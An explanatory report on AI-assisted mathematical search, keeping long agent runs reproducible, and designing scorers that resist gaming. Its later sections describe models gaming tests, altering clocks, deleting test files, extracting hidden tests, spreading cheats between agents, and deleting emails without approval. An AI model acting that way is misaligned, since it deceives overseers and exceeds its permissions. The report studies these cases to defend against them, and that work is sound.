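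Results depend heavily on how people set up the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that the way a person naturally states a problem is often unsuitable for the search. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) found AlphaEvolve sensitive to the scoring function. The paper investigated how many ways there are to divide certain ordered sets into chains, letting AlphaEvolve run for at most two minutes. The number of divisions it found fell once the sets passed a certain size, but only because the search had reached its computing limits. A loophole in the scoring function causes worse trouble, because the search will tend to find it.

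### Whether the archive is worth its cost

Two studies from 2026 compared evolutionary search with much simpler methods at equal cost, and the simpler methods did at least as well.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared simple methods with the code-evolution system ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending $20 per problem on each method. The simplest method was to ask a model for many separate programs and keep the best one, which matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A second method, which was to show the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, matched or beat it on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so individual results could be due to luck.

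In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 40 programming-contest problems that have no known best answer. They ran every method on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same budget of 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which cost about four dollars. Results on five public cases were available during the search, and hidden cases determined the final score.

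| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write many programs and keep the best | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, as reimplemented for the study | 27 | 1,402 |
| Revise one program in a single long chain | 36 | 1,458 |
| Revise for a few turns, then start again | 54 | 1,560 |

Writing many programs tests the most candidates but never corrects any of them. ShinkaEvolve does correct them, but archived programs take up almost half of each prompt, so it runs fewer tests, and it also gained less from each one. Short rounds of revision with fresh starts had the highest average. Their advantage over ShinkaEvolve and over writing many programs was clear, but in a repeat with 50 public cases the differences between the ways of revising were too small to be meaningful. The model also fully repaired a partly failing program on its next turn more often when it saw which cases had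 failed and the error messages (52% of the time, compared with 36% when it did not).

Plain repeated sampling did reasonably well on the mathematical problems in one study and poorly on the contest problems in the other. Contest programs have many parts that can be improved one at a time, which may explain the difference. Neither study tested budgets as large as AlphaEvolve's probably were, and budget size can matter. One of the nine mathematical problems asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions without overlapping. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while none of the $20 runs got past 438. For someone with a small budget, though, the sensible first approach is to revise a solution for a few turns and then start over.

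### Is it brute force?

*Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (vaibhawvipul, 2026), a personal blog post, credits Claude with good directed search and pattern matching but says that the model does not yet build new abstractions. This is a moderate version of the view that all this is brute force, with a computer trying possibilities until one works.

Knuth's case does not fit the stronger claim. Claude's brute-force attempt, exploration 2, failed. The search at exploration 18 succeeded after examining 10,932 positions in a space of 10²¹ assignments. The layers probably do not fully explain the difference, since the first attempt also lacked a good way to abandon hopeless branches early. But a faster search for m = 3 or m = 4 would still have produced only single solutions. To get a rule for every odd m, Claude had to describe a solution in terms that make sense for any m, and the layers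 provided those terms. The proofs by Park and GPT-5.4 Pro use the same layers.

Gideoni and colleagues found that, for one of their nine problems, changing the formulation improved the best bound about 20 times as much as searching had. AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested had lowered the bound for this problem, known as the uncertainty inequality, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method, including the simplest, reached 0.3482. People wrote the new formulation, as they normally do in evolutionary systems, whereas Claude reformulated Knuth's problem by itself.

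Claude did not do this reliably. In the even case it fell back on making its search faster, which is close to what the critics describe. We also can't tell from one successful hour how often a model will find a helpful description. The blog's narrower point about abstractions is harder to dismiss, because sorting vertices by the sum of their coordinates is an ordinary mathematical idea. Claude did well to choose that idea, test it and return to an old result when newer ones failed.

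### Knowing when to give up on a plan

A proof is harder to search for than a construction, because a partial proof has no obvious score. An and colleagues found that models tend to drop a plan as soon as they reach a difficult step and switch to another. After many rounds, the models have tried a series of superficially different plans without working through the hard part of any of them. They do not distinguish between a good plan carried out with a mistake and a plan that cannot work.

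In QED, one agent therefore writes the plan and another writes the proof. The plan is a set of precise intermediate statements, with a record of which ones depend on which, and it marks the hardest step. When a reviewer rejects a proof, a further agent, which the researchers call the regulator, decides how far back to go:

| Regulator's diagnosis | Next action |
|---|---|
| The plan is sound but the proof has errors | Write the proof again from the same plan |
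| The plan has gaps | Repair the plan, then write a new proof |
| The whole approach is wrong | Draw up a new plan from scratch |

Each level has a limit, for example three proofs for each version of a plan, two revisions of each plan and three plans in total. The limits make the system keep trying for a while, but not forever.

An and colleagues list the retries for 13 runs from their successful projects. Eight runs succeeded with the first plan unchanged, though five of those needed more than one attempt at the proof. Two succeeded after repairs to the first plan, and three needed a new plan. So a failed proof was often a poor reason to abandon the plan. But the list covers only successful runs, and in failed runs the system may have kept a bad plan for too long.

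On the two probability problems, QED without a separate plan kept changing its strategy and produced incomplete manuscripts of at most 10 pages. With a plan, it produced proofs of 20 and 15 pages, which cost about $1,000 and $200, and an expert accepted both. Two problems are too few to show how much the planning helped in general. The regulator is also a language model, so its diagnosis of why a proof failed can be wrong.

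### Which problems suit search

Search works best when a test is quick and exact and a failure gives some hint about what to change. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) says that systems like AlphaEvolve can only work in fields that have an automatic evaluator. This favors algorithms, computer code and finite mathematical objects. A model can also search for a proof in Lean, a proof assistant that rejects each faulty step. In laboratory science a single test may take weeks, which rules out a loop of 31 explorations in an hour.

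A quick test is not enough if its results don't show how to improve a failed candidate. A proposed M23 polynomial is easy to check, but a failed check gives little indication of how to find one that passes. Results can also be misleading. At exploration 27, a candidate had very few conflicts but no route to a solution.

Questions about what happens in the limit are harder still. One of the problems that QED failed to solve concerns a random path on a three-dimensional grid that never crosses itself. The problem is to determine whether the typical distance from start to finish grows faster than the square root of the number of steps. A computer can estimate the growth rate by simulating long paths, but no finite number of simulations settles the question. The system has to search for a proof instead, and the quality of the reviewer limits what that search can achieve.

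Search is also a weak way to show that something does not exist, unless there are few enough possibilities to check them all. Knuth's problem has no solution for m = 2, which is easy to confirm with a complete check. The graph has only 12 cycles that visit every vertex, which makes 220 sets of three, and in every set at least two cycles share an arc. For larger cases, a search may fail only because it did not try the candidates that work.

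Park's work on the same problem shows how a search by trial and error can fail. The search starts with the simplest division of the arcs, in which every arc in the first set raises i, every arc in the second raises j and every arc in the third raises k. It then repeatedly swaps arcs between two sets, so that each set keeps one arc into and one arc out of every vertex. For odd m, five such swaps lead to a solution. For even m, Park proved that no number of swaps will, because each division has a sign, plus or minus, that the swaps cannot change, and the starting division has a plus while every solution has a minus. Solutions exist for every even m from 4 up, but a program that searched this way could run forever without finding one.

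## Keeping the record of a long run intact

Claude's record of its work on Knuth's problem was incomplete. Stappers had told it to update a file called plan.md after every test program, "before doing anything else", but Knuth reports that Stappers had to remind it after every two or three programs. Some earlier search results were also lost when Claude stopped on random errors and Stappers restarted it. The solution from exploration 20, on which the general rule depended, happened to survive.

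The state of the session may also explain why Claude eventually could no longer write and run test programs for the even case. Nobody diagnosed the cause, but Claude ran many programs when Stappers later tried the even case again, so it probably didn't lack the ability in general.

Run state is everything a long run depends on, from the model's notes to the installed software. When part of it is lost, the agent usually continues with what is left, and may repeat work, treat an early guess as established fact, or report a number that no surviving program produces.

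| Run state | How a run loses it | How the loss shows |
|---|---|---|
| Working context (the text the model can currently read) | A summary replaces it, or the session crashes | The agent repeats finished work or ignores an instruction |
| Files | A later step or another agent overwrites them | A reported figure has no file behind it |
| Installed software | The agent installs packages without listing them | The program fails or behaves differently on another machine |
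| Random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) | Nobody writes it down | The same program gives a different result |
| Running jobs | A time limit or restart stops them | Output is missing or breaks off partway |
| List of failed ideas | It drops out of the context, or omits the reasons for failure | The agent tries the same idea again |

### Summaries that drop detail

Every model has a limit on how much text it can read at once, called its context window. As a run nears the limit, most harnesses have a model summarize the work so far, then continue from the summary without the original text. Developers call this compaction.

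*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent can still finish its task after its history has been summarized. The researchers collected 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and was allowed no more steps than the original run had needed from that point. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarizing models, and 68.5% with the best model, Claude Opus 5.

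This is a harsh test. The programming runs averaged under 9,000 tokens, which a real harness would not have compressed, and even an agent with its full history might sometimes need extra steps. The differences between tasks are more informative. In web research, success fell from 52.9% after early interruptions to 34.6% after late ones, while in programming it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A programming agent keeps most of its progress in files, which compaction does not change. After a late interruption, the agent could finish 71.9% of the programming tasks from the saved files without a summary, compared with 15.6% from the original files.

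Failed runs with a critical omission in the summary were 18 percentage points more likely to include repeated work than other failed runs. Some summaries also presented a tentative finding as settled, which was more common in runs that ended early than in runs that used up their steps. In mathematics, this error is more dangerous than an omission because the agent may build on a lemma it never proved.

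*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much less damage from compaction on long tasks where the agent's work stays on disk. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with how early compaction began, and GPT-5.4 held up even after 16 or more compactions. Early compaction did lower the score of the older GPT-5.3-Codex, from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers.

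Instructions did not survive as well as files. One group of tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three and the tenth omitted nearly two, although the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so once it omits a rule, the rule does not come back. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for but lost more than a third of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone.

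In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in long conversations and found that only 17% survived compaction on average. They used mostly smaller models, which may explain part of the gap. In one experiment, they told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any without approval. It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. When a separate step extracted the instructions and attached them to each summary, more than 90% survived.

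A mathematical condition such as "no three points on a line" could disappear in the same way. The problem statement and the rules of the run therefore belong in a file that the harness puts back into the context, word for word, after every compaction.

### Timeouts and shared files

A timeout can spoil a run without ending it. This may have happened to Momus, a Princeton harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the second batch of First Proof, the test on unpublished research problems. Its developers found signs of a timeout or a race condition (a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first) in at least four calls to the model. One sign was a "Disclaimer" that the harness had inserted into the output. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers said the fault had corrupted the runs. The results are therefore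 a poor measure of what Momus could do when working properly.

The organizers ran every system themselves, but their record still has two gaps. One harness returned no solution to the sixth problem because of a technical fault, and its log for that problem is missing. ChatGPT's answer to the same problem came from a retry, and nobody recorded how long that retry took. Abouzaid and colleagues disclose both gaps, so readers can allow for them.

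*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of automated experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. In one run of 30 experiments, 11 in a row failed because the scorer could not finish within its ten-minute limit. The agent kept going, and the failures ended only when a person stepped in. A harness should record a timeout as a missing result. If it records a low score instead, the agent may abandon a good idea that it never tested.

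Running several agents at once adds ways to lose work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three coding agents with and without the ability to launch sub-agents, in 2,124 runs. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. It divided the commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Only two had reported back when time ran out. Five others had written their files, but the main agent never looked for them. The program lacked some of its commands and passed 92 of 440 tests.

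Agents can also overwrite each other's changes. In *AgentRoom* (2026), each agent claims a file before editing it, and the main test produced no conflicting changes. CodeCRDT, which lets agents edit the same file at the same time, had conflicts in 5% to 10% of cases. A simpler precaution is to give each agent its own folder and combine the results in a separate step.

### Trying the same failed idea again

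Writing down a failure does not always stop an agent from repeating it. In one of the two Amazon systems, the agent had instructions not to test training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) again because it caused overfitting. The agent tested it at least six more times anyway, each time reasoning that circumstances had changed. In the other system, where one experiment took 9 to 19 hours, about five experiments repeated settings already recorded as failures. It would be safer for the harness to check each proposal against the log before starting the job.

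Sometimes an agent's record of a failure omits the cause. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents retried visual puzzles after getting into positions from which they could not win. In 79% of the retries they reached the same dead end, and having the full history did not help. In all 24 summaries they had written of the failures, the agents blamed a slip in execution or missing information, such as a click that did not register, without identifying the real cause, which was that the free holes had run out.

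In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), a separate agent writes a failure record from the finished run's files, so the record does not depend on the failed agent's account. Before a new attempt, the research agent must adopt or reject each record and give a reason tied to the specific failure.

People should also read a few entries early in a run to check that they contain something useful. On one task in *Organon* (2026), the memory stored only the first line of each report, which was always the same preamble about verification, so later attempts got no useful information from earlier ones. On another task, five of ten attempts repeated one idea because each worker received only the edits tried on the program it was modifying, not those tried on earlier versions.

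### A score that outlives its program

Suppose an agent has to choose as many whole numbers from 1 to 14 as possible with no three evenly spaced. For example, it cannot choose 3, 5 and 7 together. It writes a program, search.py, that goes through the numbers in order and keeps each one unless it would be evenly spaced with two numbers already kept.

| Step | Event | What search.py finds when run | Score in the notes |
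|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent runs the program | 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 8 |
| 2 | It edits the program to start with 1 and 3, but does not run it | 1, 3, 4, 6, 10, 12, 13 | 8 |
| 3 | The context fills up, and a summary replaces it | 1, 3, 4, 6, 10, 12, 13 | 8 |
| 4 | The agent writes its report from the summary | 1, 3, 4, 6, 10, 12, 13 | 8 |

The 8 was correct at step 1, and it is the maximum. But the report now attributes it to a program that finds only seven numbers. Someone who reruns search.py cannot tell whether the 8 was a real result, a mistake or an invention.

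Saving the eight numbers would have prevented this, since anyone can check them without knowing which program found them. The agent in *Organon* came to store its best solution in this way on one task, verified independently of the program behind it. The precaution is not enough for a result such as an average over many simulations, where the program and its data are the only evidence. The log entry should therefore tie the score to an exact version of the program:

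> Run 1. Program: search.py, version 3f9a1c. Seed: none. Output: result-1.txt. Score: 8, from check.py, version 77b20e.

The version code is a hash, a short string computed from the contents of a file. Any edit to the file almost certainly changes the hash, so a mismatch means that the score belongs to an older version of the program.

### The log and the checkpoints

Stappers's reminders show why a model should not be solely responsible for the log. The harness can write an entry whenever a program finishes and leave the model to write only the explanation. The log should be append-only, meaning the agent can add entries but not change or delete old ones.

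*AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this principle on agents that carry out tasks on websites. Agents that only added to their notes succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than agents that rewrote their notes at each step. This advantage is modest, and the rewriting agents caught up when they received much more expensive training.

An append-only log also keeps entries that are no longer true. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which an append-only memory did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while revoking contradicted entries preserved accuracy. A correction should be a new entry that identifies the old one and marks it as withdrawn. The agent can then work from a short list of entries that still hold, and anyone checking the result can still read the full log.

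A checkpoint is a saved copy of the files, the notes and the progress of any long job, from which a run can resume. Version-control software such as Git can save the files and notes with a few commands, but a long job has to save its own progress. Good times for a checkpoint are after each improvement in the score, before a large change and before each compaction. The full conversation is also worth saving for later investigation, although Salle and colleagues found that agents with access to such a copy scored no better.

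Checkpoints also allow a deliberate restart. Anthropic recommends clearing the entire context and giving a fresh agent a structured handover of the current state and next steps. It found that this helped when agents lost track of their work as their context filled up, or hurried to finish because they seemed to be near the limit. A restart would have been worth trying when Claude could no longer run its programs.

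### The final rerun

Before anyone reports the result, someone should regenerate it on a fresh machine from the saved files alone. The original machine is unsuitable for this test because it still has everything the agent installed during the run. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) tested 300 projects written by three coding agents, running each in a clean environment with only the software list and instructions that the agent had supplied. Only 68.3% worked without manual help. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) found that agents could often repair a project, but their software lists still omitted necessary packages or included unnecessary ones.

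First Proof's organizers used a clean environment from the start. For each system they launched a new cloud machine, copied over the code and the problems, and built a container, which packages a program with the software it needs. When the run finished or reached 24 hours, they collected the outputs and logs and shut the machine down.

The final rerun only needs to include running the final program, recomputing every reported figure from the saved data and rechecking the final construction or proof. Repeating the search would be impractical for something like the Navier-Stokes run, which used 10,000 agents, and a model would probably not produce the same text twice anyway. If the program makes random choices, one run should use the recorded seed and several others should use new seeds, to show whether the result depended on luck.

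Saved models can be tested in a similar way without new training. Chandran and colleagues tested their best model on purchases from 11 different dates. Its six recommendations included the customer's next purchase 6.90% of the time on the best date and 6.18% on average across the 11 dates. That average was still well above the 3.79% for the version engineers had tuned by hand.

When a rerun gives a different figure from the one in the report, the report has to change unless someone can recover the version of the program that produced the original figure. In the search.py example, the agent can restore the program from step 1 and report 8. Without a checkpoint or the saved numbers, it can only report 7.

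## Designing a score that cannot be passed without solving the problem

A rerun can confirm that a program gets its reported score, but the scorer itself may be wrong. Test gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means passing a test by exploiting a weakness in it, without doing the task it is meant to measure. It happens even when people wrote the scorer carefully and without the model's help.

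AlphaEvolve exploited its scorer on the first of the 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). The problem concerns a function that is never negative and has total area 1, and a copy of it shifted sideways by some distance between 0 and 1. Their overlap is the area under the product of the two. The goal is to find a function whose smallest overlap, across all these shifts, is as large as possible. Mathematicians knew a function that reaches 0.37 and had proved that none can exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the areas numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

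### How a search finds the scorer's mistakes

A numerical estimate of an area uses the function's values at a limited number of points and relies on the function behaving well between them. The function sin²(10πx), for example, is zero at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. A scorer that evaluates it only at those points will calculate the area under it from 0 to 1 as zero, but the true area is 1/2. Similarly, −sin²(10πx) would pass a check for negative values made only at those points, although it is negative everywhere between them. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit scorers that tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points.

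A person would rarely propose such a function by accident, but a search tends to find one because it keeps and builds on whatever raises the score, whether the gain comes from better mathematics or from an error in the scorer.

Even a small error rate matters when a run makes many attempts. Suppose a scorer wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts. Over 100 failed attempts, it would pass one on average, and the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 1,000 failed attempts, it would pass ten on average, and if the model cannot solve the problem, those would be the only passes. To keep the chance of any false success at 5% over 10,000 failed attempts, the scorer could wrongly pass only about one in 200,000.

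This calculation is too optimistic for a search that learns from its results, because it treats the errors as random. A flaw in a scorer usually produces the same error every time it scores a given candidate, so scoring that candidate again does not help. Once the search has found the flaw, it will also produce more candidates that exploit it.

### What gaming looks like

Some programs pass a test by special-casing, which means recognizing the test's inputs and returning the expected outputs for those inputs alone. In mathematics, a program can do this by storing the digits of a number instead of finding a formula for it. HorizonMath, a benchmark described in *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), accepts a formula if it matches the number's value to high precision. Stored digits would match too, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers. Running a program on new inputs or reading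 its code usually reveals special-casing.

A model can also alter the test itself. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had replaced the function that reads the clock, which gave the scorer a false running time. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites that case and another in which a developer's programming assistant deleted the test file when the tests failed.

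Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had to withdraw speed claims for a similar reason in February 2025. It had announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make programs for graphics chips run 10 to 100 times faster, but outside users could not reproduce some of the gains. The company acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in how the scorer handled memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

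Other models find the answers instead of working them out. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair real software. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful repairs, Claude had retrieved a known fix. An open problem has no known answer to retrieve, but an agent may still get at the scorer's test cases or source code. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions on one task contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests, and that on another task the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.

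Numerical tolerance is another weakness. Computers round most numbers, so scorers often treat two values as equal when they are only close. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that the 12th powers of two positive whole numbers never add up to the 12th power of another. But 3987¹² + 4365¹² and 4472¹² agree in their first ten digits, so a scorer that compared only those digits would accept them as a counterexample. A scorer that used exact arithmetic would reject them. Divisibility also shows that they differ, because 3987 and 4365 are divisible by 3 and 4472 is not. AlphaEvolve's irregular functions were easy to catch because their scores were impossible, but an exploit that raises the score by a believable amount is much harder to notice.

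Gaming also makes it hard to tell what a model can do. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested on the same harness. How METR counted the cheating was the main factor in its estimate of the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

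| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks.

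### What instructions change

Zhong and colleagues measured cheating with tasks that nobody can pass honestly. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a model change the tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a test might require a prime-checking program to report that 7 is not prime. They told agents to prioritize the description over the tests and not to edit the tests, so any pass broke the instructions.

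GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks drawn from large software projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained programs with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so the comparisons between conditions are more useful than the exact rates, which are out of date.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
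|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short programs | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short programs | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

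The strict instructions told the model to look for flawed tests, and to stop and explain if it found one. The option to stop went further by ending the run as soon as the model flagged an error. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Short requests had little effect when METR tried them in 2025. In figures that Rogero reprints, models gamed the test in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. These rates are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 runs per prompt, too few to distinguish 70% from 80%. The requests may have had little effect because "do not cheat" gives the model no acceptable alternative to passing the test. Zhong and colleagues described the fault the model might meet and told it what to do instead. The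 two studies also used different tasks and models, so this explanation is only a guess.

Some researchers attribute gaming to badly specified tasks, and part of the evidence supports them. Rogero recalls an early program that was supposed to finish a boat race but learned to circle and collect power-ups because that scored well. It had no concept of cheating. Under the loosest prompt in *ImpossibleBench*, the model was told both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. It could not do both, so a model that passed might have chosen the second instruction over the first.

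But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time with the next loosest prompt, which did not mention passing tests. With the strict prompt, o3 still cheated in a third of cases, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Rogero cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of gaming episodes, often presenting the exploit as ordinary problem-solving.

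METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes this behavior to training that rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. So models often game a test knowingly, but the evidence does not show that they have any aim beyond passing it.

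The distinction mainly affects how someone running a search would fix the problem. Clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding. They are less reliable when a model understands the rule and breaks it, and they may not help at all when a search finds an error in the scorer by chance.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents are much more likely to cheat after seeing a cheat succeed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Agents could report the faulty test but were forbidden to write code to get past it. Working alone, 7% of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest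 work.

Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, a model reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 agents who saw one went on to cheat. This suggests that agents used the record to learn how to cheat as well as to judge whether cheating was allowed. A chat message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, was more effective, reducing cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84 in an experiment where the code had no labels. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

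The wording of the task mattered even when agents had no cheat to copy. When Vaid told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to another.

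Vaid's result suggests a risk for evolutionary search, although Vaid did not study it. A program that exploited the scorer would enter the archive and then appear in later prompts as an example of accepted work. Anyone who finds such a program should repair the scorer and remove the program and its descendants from the archive, because marking them as rejected may not be enough. Restarting the agents is also worthwhile. On a second problem in the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat broke the rule 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

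### Open problems that a program can check

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* combines open research problems with automatic scorers. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians judges whether a solution would matter. Even in the lowest tier, a problem must be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Epoch AI accepts a problem only if a program can check a proposed solution, which favors questions that ask for a particular object or an algorithm. The collection started with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026.

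The scorer is most reliable when it can check the whole claim. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. A program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows using whole numbers, and any grid that passes is a solution. In August 2026, Epoch AI marked this problem as solved by a team of three people and Claude, and the M23 problem as solved by mathematicians who had worked with AI.

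For problems about infinitely many cases, Epoch AI runs the submitted algorithm on a challenge set of cases too large for a plain search. It adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

On July 31, 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their scorers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity." One was the "breakthrough" problem of deciding whether a single crossing change can untie a knot. According to *Deciding Unknotting Number One*, a submitted algorithm had to classify 300 hidden knot diagrams correctly within an hour. Epoch AI had warned from the start that a collection of ad hoc methods might pass.

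An algorithm that is wrong on one in a thousand knots like those in the test does not solve the problem, but it will classify all 300 correctly about 74% of the time. Even an algorithm that is wrong on 1% of such knots will pass about 5% of the time. The scorer could also reject a correct algorithm for being too slow, because the one-hour limit allows an average of 12 seconds per diagram.

The other problem was to construct a surface of a certain kind with at least eight singular points, where the surface is not smooth. Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities* allowed three methods of construction. A month before the removal, Epoch AI had noted that the scorer could not yet handle one of them, so a correct construction by that method could have failed. Epoch AI later removed another problem because any counterexample might be too large for its scorer to check.

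Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the removals as evidence that purpose-built scorers are error-prone and take a lot of work to write. Their benchmark instead requires a proof in Lean, so no one has to write a new checker for each problem. But many scientific questions have no formal version, and a search for a numerical construction still needs a score at every step.

### Building and testing the scorer

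*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes the mathematician responsible for designing scores "that genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". It helps to first write down what a passing score would establish. If the answer is a single object, the scorer should check every condition the object must satisfy.

The scorer should use whole numbers or exact fractions wherever it can, which sometimes means restricting the candidates. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they returned to their first problem, they would allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The overlap between such a function and its shifted copy changes linearly as the shift goes from one whole number of steps to the next. Its minimum therefore occurs at one of a finite list of shifts, and if the heights are fractions, a program can calculate it exactly.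 The restriction excludes some functions, but AlphaEvolve still improved the known bounds on several related problems with this set-up.

If rounding is unavoidable, someone has to prove that it does not matter. When AlphaEvolve looked for ways to fit equal spheres around a central one, its scorer added up the amounts by which they overlapped. The researchers aimed for a total below about 10⁻²⁰ and used a mathematical result to show that such a near-solution could be turned into an exact one.

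Hidden tests are useful when the answer is a program or a rule. In Zhong and colleagues' study, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest performance, since a model learns less when it cannot see which test failed. Letting agents submit repeatedly and see their failures raised the average pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent see one set of cases during the search and keep a second set for the final decision. The scorer should return as little as possible from the second set, because every result reveals something about those cases.

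The agent must not be able to change the scorer, and a written rule against it is not enough. Making the test files read-only prevents direct edits but not special-casing of the tests. Adamczewski uses three isolated containers with no network access. The agent works in the first, its submission is compiled in the second, and the third checks the result against a clean copy of the problem. Only the submitted proof leaves the agent's container, so changes the agent makes to its own copy of the software cannot affect the result.

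Even this scorer was imperfect. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with a second program, the new program did not confirm solutions to five conjectures, whose formal statements had an unusual defect, but it accepted two proofs that the first program had rejected for lack of computing resources. The total fell from 147 solved conjectures to 144. A second, separately written scorer is an easy way to find such cases before anyone announces a result.

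Before the search begins, whoever built the scorer should test it on answers already known to be right or wrong. Epoch AI runs its scorers on easier versions of its problems that have known solutions, which can show whether the scorers reject correct answers. To check whether a scorer accepts wrong answers, its builder can try, for example, an empty submission, a correct object with one entry changed, and any exploit that worked on an earlier scorer. Zhong and colleagues checked their altered tests on large projects by submitting the original repair and an empty one, both of which should have failed. They removed the tests that either one passed, which were 8.8% of the tests with a single wrong value and 3.4% of the contradictory ones.

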